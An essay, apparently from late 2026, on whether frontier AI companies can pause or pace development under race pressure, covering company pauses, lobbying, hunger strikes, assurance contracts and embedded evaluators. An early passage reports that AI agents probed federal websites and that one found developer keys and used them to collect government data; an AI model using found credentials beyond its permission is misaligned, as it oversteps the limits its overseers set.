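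In September, two sets of incidents became public on the same day. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that news of the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. One agent found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, all of which turned out to be public. OpenAI attributed the pause to the chatbot incident. But lawmakers were already pressing the companies to slow down, and OpenAI had good reason to look careful when it was about to tell federal agencies about its agents' behaviour.

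The November delay is the hardest to explain. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Protest may have contributed. In mid-November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. But if this was the delay that Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus, the demonstration came too late to cause it, as did the rumours about broken encryption that spread on the weekend before the essay.

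Criticism from researchers in the preceding months could still have contributed. So could METR's finding, a few weeks before the essay, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself. At twice its old speed, a company that halted completely for six weeks would still make 77 percent more progress in a year than it did before.

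Staff concern is a more plausible explanation for another step, Amodei's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which he made four days after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, because the promise came in a long essay on AI policy that would have taken more than four days to write.

Governments had the most immediate effect when they used legal powers. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Because the government imposed it, the halt is not evidence of what Anthropic would do alone.

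OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work quickly when they saw a specific danger, even though their rivals kept going. A company can therefore pause under race pressure, but the pressure may make it wait for more serious danger and may shorten the pause, which would fit the timing of OpenAI's decisions. If a company pauses only after an accident, it has already taken the risk that the pause is meant to fix.

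### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Axios wrote in August that every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, but it named only OpenAI and Anthropic as pausing work or limiting releases. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI may have stopped training runs without announcing it, as Anthropic apparently did at first. Still, a company deserves no credit for a pause it hasn't publicly claimed, and activists can ask each of the three whether it stopped anything after its own incidents.

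All three have accepted other kinds of delay without waiting for rivals. In 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people after users ridiculed its historical images, and took about six months to restore the feature. The same year, Meta postponed training its models on Europeans' public posts after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to, and did not begin until May 2025. In January 2026, Musk's company stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, after some governments had blocked the chatbot or opened investigations.

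None of these steps dealt with catastrophic risk, and giving up an image feature is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a frontier training run. But two of them lasted far longer than any safety pause of 2026. Embarrassment and pressure from regulators led companies to hold back when general warnings about superintelligence had not, perhaps because each complaint concerned one feature or data source that the company could identify and switch off.

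### Sacks's dare

In September, David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that since they were the frontier, the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to agree not to build it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also told them to stop claiming that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process to replace product liability. In a Bloomberg interview relayed by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he called product safety a basic obligation and said the companies seemed to be bargaining with it.

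His advice has a flaw. If he meant that the two companies should agree not to build superintelligence, competition law may forbid that agreement, and Sacks refuses them the waiver. If he meant that each should decide separately, the advice is lawful but does nothing about the loss to whichever company stops first.

Sacks thinks liability and the market already give companies enough reason to be careful. He is right about ordinary harms, but not about a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth or leaves nobody to sue. Amodei partly answered Sacks in November, when he said, as Mowshowitz quotes him, that he wants regulation in addition to liability and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. So Anthropic, at least, is not asking for an approval process in place of liability.

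Sacks said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic". But someone can challenge the other side to act without wanting it to, and his question would be just as good if a protester asked it. He did accept some transparency and auditing rules, provided that the auditors had no ties to AI companies, which gives activists a point of agreement with an administration that rejects almost everything else they want.

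Both companies have since taken steps without government permission. Amodei responds to doubts about Anthropic's sincerity by writing that "at many points" the company gave up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic sometimes makes real short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases circumstances forced its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

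### What Coxon said about the race

Coxon's resignation on September 8 brought the best-known accusation from inside the companies. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Many people took the posts as proof that talk of race pressure was a cover for ambition, but his account gives that view less support than they assumed.

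Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply taken in what is at stake for civilisation. He said people at Anthropic understand it well but "are locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. If he is right, Anthropic's staff sincerely believe in race pressure. He objected to their acceptance of it, which he called a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from "a private company's Slack". He said that anyone who tries to solve alignment at speed should first be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists.

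He was also optimistic about coordination and thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more viable. He thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

This is one researcher's impression of two large organisations, and he published no documents to support it. But two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One, Evan Hubinger, confirmed the fear of extinction but maintained that Anthropic was trying its best. Neither company immediately answered AP's questions. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Its hiring and training decisions since then are a better test of that claim than a reply to Coxon would have been.

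### Warnings inside OpenAI

Since at least 2024, former employees have accused OpenAI's leaders of brushing safety concerns aside. In May of that year Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI had promised Leike's team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it and OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

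Two months later, employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had pressed its safety staff to finish testing a new model, GPT-4o, in time for a May launch date. The company launched it the day before Google's annual developer conference. A spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Competition with Google could explain the hurried tests. It explains the missing computing power less well, because OpenAI chose the figure itself, knowing about its rivals, and could have announced a smaller one. By 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was saying publicly that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The leadership's statements have changed since 2024, and the two pauses suggest that the change extends to some of its actions.

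### What the companies lobby for

A company that races only because its rivals do should welcome a law that slows them all, since nobody would have to go first. Its lobbying is therefore a useful test of its sincerity. If it opposes a rule that would bind its rivals equally, it must have some objection other than losing to them.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote in September that tech companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. OpenAI's history partly supports this. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. TIME reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2024, the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that would also have covered Google, Meta and Anthropic. In 2025,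 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releases would be disastrous.

Bores has experienced this himself. He sponsored New York's law on frontier AI and then ran for Congress. In November 2025, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, made him its first target. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money.

OpenAI said in 2024 that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, not from individual states. A company can also object to a badly written bill without objecting to its purpose. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls for government measures that shift incentives and help companies coordinate their pace. It promises specific proposals "soon", which will be easier to judge than the general call.

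Anthropic's record is better, though it asked for changes to SB 1047 that weakened the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm occurred. It then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Amodei opposed a 2025 attempt to block state laws without replacing them with a federal one, and still thinks states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas.

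The fairest comparison is between a company's conditional promise and a bill that would meet the condition. Senator Bernie Sanders said after Coxon's resignation that he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. A company that has said it would slow down if its American rivals did could back such a bill or explain which provision it objects to. Competition from China would be a relevant objection to a nationwide pause, but the company would then have to say how long a national pause it could accept.

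### Signs of a real constraint

OpenAI's August pause showed how Anthropic treats its conditional promise of June. The pause did not fully meet the condition, because only one rival had stopped, for two weeks, and no outsider had confirmed it. But a company that was only waiting for others would probably have asked what proof it could get and offered to match the pause. Anthropic replied that its guardrails made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI now has the same opportunity, since Anthropic's delay runs into January. If OpenAI neither matches any part of that delay nor says what evidence it would need, its own calls for pacing will be harder to take seriously.

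If race pressure really limits how long a company can pause, the company should also pause longer when its lead is larger. Anthropic announced its longest delay soon after its newest model had scored five points higher than Astra, which is consistent with such a limit. If Anthropic's next lead is larger and its delay is shorter, race pressure will not explain the shorter delay.

Companies that have paused can now report what they lost by pausing. OpenAI knows how many customers and researchers left during those 25 days and how far its plans slipped. If the losses were heavy, OpenAI would have good reason to publish them, because they would be the best evidence yet that no company can slow down alone. If it says only that competition makes longer pauses impossible, activists can ask for the figures from the pauses it has already taken.

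## Choose a demand the company can grant

OpenAI could publish what it lost from its two pauses even if no rival did the same, but it would lose most of its business if it stopped training for good. Most activist demands fall between these two, and earlier protest movements offer some guidance on which demands a target will grant.

### When a target gives way

The political scientist Joseph Luders studied how businesses and officials in the American South responded to the civil rights movement. In his theory, which Turner and De Fazio summarise, a target gives in when it believes the disruption cost is higher than the concession cost. The disruption cost is what it loses if the protest continues, and the concession cost is what it loses by giving in. Luders (2012), in *Local Struggles*, also counts what the target expects third parties to do. For example, a restaurant owner who served Black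 customers might lose white ones.

Activists don't have to convince their target that they are right. In Birmingham, Alabama, the real estate magnate Sidney Smyer led the business elite's push for integration after a boycott and other disruption, yet he said in May 1963, "I'm still a segregationist," according to ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*. An AI executive could likewise think activists are wrong about extinction and still grant their demands.

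How a target responds depends on Luders's two costs. It accommodates when the cost of disruption is high and the cost of concession is low, and resists when the reverse is true. It wavers when both are high, and tends to do what others in its position are doing when both are low.

Some companies are more exposed to activist pressure than others. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, asked why some boycotted corporations concede and others don't. He drew his cases from newspaper reports of American boycotts between 1990 and 2005. About a quarter of the companies conceded, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. Heavy media attention, earlier damage to the company's reputation and falling sales made success more likely, according to civilresistance.info's *Brayden King*. The data leave out boycotts that newspapers didn't cover,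 so the success rate for all boycotts is probably lower.

A company with a good reputation often responds to activist pressure by advertising its virtues. McDonnell and King (2013) examined this reaction in *Keeping up Appearances*. Activists who press Anthropic run a particular risk of getting another essay about safety, because its business rests partly on a reputation for caution. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked that reputation on November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading. The shares still opened 34 percent above the offer price, so any harm the statement did to Anthropic did not come from investors.

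Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research reports that King has also suggested companies might do better to "wait it out", because the public can't follow any one controversy for long. A frontier developer that makes news every week for other reasons is well placed to wait.

### What race pressure adds

Race pressure makes it more costly for a company to concede to a protest, but doesn't change how much the protest's disruption would cost it. By the rough estimate given earlier, a six-week delay to pretraining would cost Anthropic $1.6 billion in postponed sales. If rivals carried on and took 1 percent of its customers' spending for a year, the delay would cost about $0.7 billion more, or $2.3 billion in total. A protest that threatened to cost Anthropic $2 billion would therefore win the delay only if rivals had stopped too.

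A march costs a company far less than $2 billion. But a race can make some kinds of disruption more expensive, because researchers who resign and customers who cancel may go to a competitor. Employees therefore have far more leverage per person than marchers.

A promise to slow down only if all rivals do avoids race pressure altogether. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that all of Anthropic's rivals will slow down. Because Anthropic would then be unlikely to have to delay, promising a six-week delay would cost it $16 million on average (1 percent of $1.6 billion), but would also give the public only a 1 percent chance of a delay.

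Activists sometimes hope that militants will make a company more willing to deal with moderates. Sociologists call the effect of a movement's militants on its moderates, whether helpful or harmful, the radical flank effect. In his study of the civil rights movement, Herbert Haines found that donations to moderate Black organisations grew as militant ones became prominent in the 1960s. Militants can also hurt moderates if the public blames the whole movement for what its most extreme members do. They can help moderates win a concession only if it is one the target can grant. A company facing blockades from one group may be glad to settle with another that wants outside inspectors. If both groups want it to shut down its research for good, it has nobody to settle with, and more disruption only makes it spend more on guards.

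Violence makes the harmful version much more likely. After an attack on Sam Altman in April 2026, Stop AI, a group that protests outside the laboratories, told Fortune (2026) that the suspect had asked on its public forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting when told it would, the group said. Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders, said some members were now anxious about being associated with the attack. She thought this made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".

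### What each demand costs

The table ranks demands by their cost to a company whose rivals change nothing.

| Demand | What the company loses | What the public gains |
|---|---|---|
| A public statement | Almost nothing, unless it frightens customers | A position to hold the company to |
| Disclosure | Some staff time, and perhaps embarrassment | Evidence for judging the company's claims |
| Outside inspection | Control over what critics learn, with some risk of leaks | A check on later promises |
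| A delayed release | Sales, but no research time | Protection from misuse while the delay lasts |
| A training delay with an end date | Sales, research time or both | Time for safety work, and perhaps a later arrival of dangerous capabilities |
| An indefinite halt | Its lead, and eventually its business | One fewer company adding to the danger |

The ranking is approximate, and demands that cost the company more don't always do more good. For example, a 14-day waiting period slows research more than releasing a model six weeks late does, and costs less in sales. A group worried about recursive self-improvement should ask for the waiting period, even though a late release is more newsworthy.

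A delay also achieves little if the company does nothing with it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's slowdowns were a good first step, but companies needed to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place, which still seemed to be missing. He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify.

A good demand might be that, until the end of 2027, Anthropic wait 30 days before using any new model to improve later ones, and let the embedded evaluators report whether it did. Anthropic has already agreed to try 14 days, so the demand extends something it accepts. If it objects that 30 days is too long, it has to explain why 14 days is acceptable. The demand also has an end date and someone to check compliance.

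PauseAI, a campaign group, would object to bargaining over days. Its *Theory of Change* calls for a global halt to frontier development until it is safe and under democratic control. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that a movement needs one clear, defensible demand, and that believing a pause is impossible helps make it impossible. Demanding a global halt is a reasonable way to recruit people, but it is less useful in a meeting with one company, which can't grant it. A movement can demand the halt from governments and still ask each company for something it can do.

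The activist Elliot Callender made no demands from the middle of the table. In late November 2026 he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes his eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. Anthropic could meet two by itself. It could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could halt all AI research and training and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. Two more depended on governments. The other four, such as his health failing or his finding a better use for his time, were not really demands.

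The warning is close to what Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus, so the company would struggle to call it false. It might still lose customers to rivals without the label, and Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI next. The halt is a much larger demand. Eighty percent of the cash Anthropic held after its share sale is about $176 billion. On November 30, the eighth day of the strike, Anthropic announced its six-week delay, which met none of the eight conditions. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that Callender was still there on December 2, his tenth day.

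### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Two earlier hunger strikes allow a rough comparison of demands, because they used the same tactic and began within a week of each other. Guido Reichstadter, 45, began his outside Anthropic on September 1, 2025, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. According to the SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives through AI development, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

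Reichstadter left a letter with the lobby's security guard asking Amodei for a meeting. Two weeks into the strike, Anthropic had not publicly responded.

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days later. He too wanted the race to stop, but he asked for much less. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduces his request that Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if every other major AI company agreed to stop. Google DeepMind told The Verge that safety had always been a priority, but did not make the statement Trazzi wanted. Trazzi ended his strike within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Another protester, Denys Sheremet, continued.

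Neither company granted even the easy requests. A meeting would have taken Amodei an hour, and the sentence would have taken Hassabis less. On Luders's theory, the companies had little reason to agree because the strikes did them very little harm. Granting a hunger striker's request may also encourage another strike, a risk the table doesn't include.

Mikhail Samin, who also campaigns on AI risk, criticised the strikes at the time. He argued that a hunger strike is suited to making its target look like a villain, and he couldn't see what this would achieve. He also thought Trazzi's sentence would be useless as a commitment, because the other companies would almost certainly never all agree unless the US government told them to. He suggested instead asking DeepMind to call on the government to stop everyone.

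Trazzi replied that he was not casting Hassabis as a villain, that his request was reasonable, and that he had given three interviews to journalists in a day. Another commenter thought the demand was clever for the same reason Samin disliked it. In this commenter's view, DeepMind would give up little by accepting it, since the condition would never be met, and the campaign would get a publicity victory. In January 2026, Trazzi released a 22-minute documentary as his fuller answer to Samin. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi (2026) says that DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally.

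About twelve days after that post, Hassabis gave his qualified yes at Davos to a pause by every company and country. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* interpreted his and Amodei's remarks there mainly as expressions of helplessness. But Hassabis's answer was close to the sentence Trazzi had asked for four months earlier.

Nobody has produced evidence that the strike caused Hassabis's answer at Davos. He had refused to sign the 2023 pause letter, saying a pause was no use unless the whole world joined, including China. He set the same condition at Davos, so he may not have changed his mind. He was also answering an interviewer, so he could respond without appearing to give in to anyone. That may be a reason for activists to have a journalist, a shareholder or a legislator ask their question.

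Samin was right that the sentence would not stop anything, and a change of leadership has since weakened it. By August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu was leading DeepMind and reporting directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Fortune (2026). The opinion Hassabis gave onstage in January doesn't bind either of them. Activists who want Google to stand by it should ask Pichai to put it in writing.

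### The same demand on the march

On March 21, 2026, Trazzi's group took his request to other companies, marching to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask their chief executives whether they would pause if every other major AI company did. The event page by Stop The AI Race (2026) lists 189 attendees and quotes Hassabis's Davos answer as a precedent, so his answer was of at least some use in pressing his rivals. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, Campbell (2026) quotes Trazzi as saying "I think we can enforce" the conditional pause once everyone has agreed to it.

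Anthropic came closest to granting the request when it said in June that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did. Gizmodo called this "halfhearted". The statement also opens by requiring that systems for verifying a slowdown exist first, and they don't yet. As with Hassabis, there is no sign that protest led to the statement.

About 200 people from 13 groups marched again on July 11, this time to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trazzi explained that an executive who "expects" to pause has not committed to pausing. He had a point, but the new demand also required China to stop, which made the promise easier to give and less likely to take effect. The writer Robin Sloan joined because the group wanted something that a company could conceivably do, and he says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a march about AI being bad in general.

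Amodei and Altman called for government intervention, but the federal government did not respond. The group then changed its target and asked San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. A city pause would not have covered the data centres elsewhere where the companies train their models, and the companies could have moved their staff.

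### The employees asked Washington

The employees who signed the July petition, "Pacing the Frontier," had more leverage over their companies than any marcher, but they asked those companies for nothing. Instead, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

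Addressing Washington made sense because a government can hold every company to the same rules at the same time and can back the verification that Anthropic's June statement sets as a condition. Samin had proposed roughly the same thing ten months before. But the signatories included Amodei, Anthropic's science chief Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, people who could have started some of this work themselves. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said he would like the labs to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

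The government was reluctant to agree. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that the Trump administration had argued that international AI governance would hold the United States back in competing with China. The petition set no deadline and named no agency or bill, so officials could do nothing for months without rejecting it.

The letter had some effect on a company instead. According to Fortune, Anthropic cited the letter when describing its own temporary slowdowns around the start of September, and promised to say more within weeks about how it would contribute to coordination. Amodei's essay followed on September 12. The same employees might have got this response sooner with a specific request to Anthropic.

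### When to press a company and when to press the state

A company is the right target for demands it can meet alone and outsiders can check. These include every demand in the table down to a training delay with an end date. Demands for an indefinite halt, for equal limits on every developer, or for anything that needs an antitrust exemption or China's agreement belong with the government.

Activists can also influence government by putting pressure on companies. Andrews and Gaby's *Local Protest and Federal Policy* (2015) examines why President Kennedy took up major civil rights legislation in 1963. Most of the protests targeted local restaurants, cinemas and hotels, and they influenced the federal government indirectly. Banerjee, Young and Schwartz's *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes*, which studies federal anti-poverty funding in the South from 1965 to 1968, likewise argues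 for disrupting business opponents, whereas most activists would target officials. Unlike the Southern restaurants, several frontier developers already say they want national rules. Activists can ask such a company to endorse a particular bill, a concession it can make alone for very little money.

A campaign against a company usually fails quietly because the company ignores it, publishes something reassuring, or makes a promise and later revises it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Success also carries a risk, because if the most responsive company attracts the most protest, the others learn to say less. Protesters have repeatedly gone to Anthropic, partly because it admits the danger and sometimes gives way. A campaign that wins something from Anthropic should soon take the same request to OpenAI, Google and Meta, as Callender intended to.

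A campaign aimed at the state can fail because officials refuse, act too late, or settle for a voluntary accord. It also gives companies an excuse to wait. Its success depends more on political conditions than on the quality of the demand, and activists have little influence over an administration that thinks pausing means losing to China. In the meantime, they can keep asking companies for smaller concessions.

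Making demands of a company and Congress at once works only if each has its own task. On October 20, 2026, protesters rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a national walkout to "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* shows that the walkout's partners ranged from National Nurses United to Stop the AI Race. The protesters wanted a freeze on rapid development and better regulation from Congress, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). OpenAI can't pass a law, and it can answer a call for a general freeze by pointing to its rivals. It would have had more trouble deflecting a request to name the bill it supports and say how long it will wait before using its next model for research.

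## Turn separate promises into a joint commitment

OpenAI might answer that it will wait 30 days before using its next model for research if its rivals wait too. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait, and Google might say it would wait if the rest of the industry did. All three could be sincere and still keep racing, because they would have promised different things on different conditions. To act together, companies need a common trigger so that they all start at once, a list of who has to take part, a way to check on each other, and a penalty for cheating. None of the conditional promises made in 2026 has all of these, and most have none.

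### Nothing binds until the fifth company signs

An assurance contract takes effect only when enough parties have signed it. Crowdfunding sites work the same way, charging backers only if their total pledges reach a target.

A contract could name Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and commit each signatory to wait 60 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The commitment would take effect on the first day of the month after the fifth signature. If the fifth signature didn't arrive within six months, the other signatures would lapse. For example, if Anthropic signed in January, OpenAI and Google in February, and SpaceXAI in March, none of the four would have to wait in April. If Meta then signed on May 10, the commitment would bind all five from June 1.

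This contract specifies the trigger and the parties. It also avoids the deadlock between companies that each promise to slow down after the others have, because each company waits only for signatures, and signing requires almost nothing of it until the last company signs. In the meantime, everyone can see which company is holding up the rest.

Signing makes sense even in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs given earlier, and the other four companies treated as a single player, company A gets 2 from racing if any of the others refuses to sign, whether or not A signs. If all the others sign, A gets 2 from a race if it refuses and 3 from a joint slowdown if it signs, or 4 in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would do even better by racing while the others slow down, but they won't slow down unless A signs.

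A could still sign and then cheat, which would raise its payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 4. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 2 points to deter A. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 10. Each company could deposit a large sum with a third party and forfeit it if it is caught cheating.

Requiring every signature gives each company a veto. If each of five companies is 90 percent likely to sign, and they decide independently, the chance that all five sign is only 59 percent. If any four signatures are enough, the chance that the contract starts is 92 percent. But the fifth company could then race while the others wait, and each might delay signing in the hope of being the fifth. One compromise is to start with four signatures for three months and continue only if the fifth company joins.

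Real companies would have other reasons to hesitate. They would probably want an antitrust exemption first, because the contract would be an agreement between competitors. They might also want a clause that suspends the contract if a Chinese developer gets too close. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted in October that OpenAI would soon get a "reality check" on how hard it is to do pacing, let alone get all the frontier developers to agree on it.

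### What embedded evaluators can see

Once the contract takes effect, each company needs to know whether the others are waiting. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators for this purpose. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. With access close to an employee's, they could see when a training run ended, read records of who used the new model and for what, and question staff.

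Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, Amodei wrote in November, and OpenAI has promised to admit them. The two companies and Google were also setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a joint body to support such evaluators and standardise incident reporting, according to *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, an October article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. They planned to launch it by early 2027 but disagreed about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Meta and SpaceXAI have endorsed outside auditors through the White House accord, but those auditors need not work inside the company.

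Even an evaluator the company welcomed would miss things. A few people can't read everything that thousands of AI agents do in a day, so they would depend on the company's own logs and search tools. They would also have trouble telling safety work from capabilities work. Under a waiting period, researchers may still use the new model for safety work, and a better tool for finding faults in training code helps with both. Work done at a contractor or in another part of the parent company might not appear in the logs.

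Staff may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. 龙 reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for improperly sharing information with outside organisations, and that some employees privately doubted the company's commitment to safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the researchers' colleagues will want written protection before they speak freely.

Evaluators at one company can't tell it what its rivals are doing unless someone collects findings from evaluators across companies. The new standards authority could publish one line per model stating whether its developer kept to the waiting period. That would reassure rivals without revealing how anyone's model works.

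Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings against it. They had seen many of the problems and had the legal power to make the bank fix them. Embedded evaluators at AI companies have no such power. A company that ignored them would risk only bad publicity, unless it had signed a contract with a penalty or a law gave someone the power to act.

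### Four ways to limit pace

A contract also has to state what the companies are limiting. Each of the four main proposals requires someone to measure something different.

| Limit | What someone has to measure | An easy way round it | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Time between the end of training and first use in capability research | Make many small improvements, none of which counts as a new model | Amodei; the AI Futures Project, which wants a longer wait |
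| Cap on computing power for AI research | How much computing goes into making models more capable | Record capability research as safety work | The AI Futures Project |
| Block on models without a sufficient safety case | Whether the evidence of safety is good enough | Choose flattering tests | Amodei; OpenAI, as a condition for passing its proposed thresholds |
| Limit on how far AI may exceed people | Perplexity, a score for predicting text | Improve the model after pretraining | Altman, Brockman and Pachocki of OpenAI |

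The waiting period is the easiest to check, since evaluators mostly need two dates. Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially. But *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) points out that the company can continue its research with the best model it has already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one.

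Anthropic's own trial has another gap. Read literally, its terms let researchers use an unfinished version of a model while training continues, because the 14-day wait begins "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). A joint rule could close this gap by covering unfinished versions too. Häggström thinks the problem is much bigger than the wording. He had compared Amodei's September plan to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85. Amodei has said the wait could grow over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

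Evaluators would check a cap on computing power by examining what a company's chips were doing and adding up the computing power spent on capability research. The cap has to cover the whole company, since OpenAI's other models took up most of the capacity that its August restrictions freed. A cap meant to last should also be a fixed amount rather than a share of the company's computing power. A company that has 100 units and spends 64 on capability research would have to drop to 15 under a 15 percent cap. If it then expanded to 427 units, it could spend 64 on research again and stay within the cap. A company that doubled its capacity every year would reach that size in about two years.

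A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Blocking models that lack one addresses the danger directly, without delaying companies that solve their safety problems quickly. But it is hard to decide what counts as safe enough. Lifland thinks the current science of risk assessment makes contested judgement calls unavoidable, and he would rather cap computing power. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's interests against their own.

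龙 reports that Anthropic sent lawmakers a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department stop a company from training or using a model that might cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would also require companies to undergo at least two independent safety evaluations a year. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed regulation of this kind because they thought it would burden newer developers and lead to regulatory capture. The numerical thresholds make the bill more precise, but someone would still have to predict whether a model could do that much harm.

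### Altman's limit and the dispute over perplexity

On November 30, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they said the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it was to keep people in control. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

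The proposal leaves out most of what a joint commitment needs. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did write that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) implies that Altman is himself in a position to act on his worry.

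OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, which is lower when a pretrained model is better at predicting the next fragment of a text. It tests its models on internal computer code that it keeps out of their training. It reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments, and the later models among 2.1.

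Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected on December 4 that each company measures perplexity on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. An evaluator could make them comparable by testing every company's models on the same secret text. The companies also divide text into fragments differently, so the evaluator would have to score the models per character.

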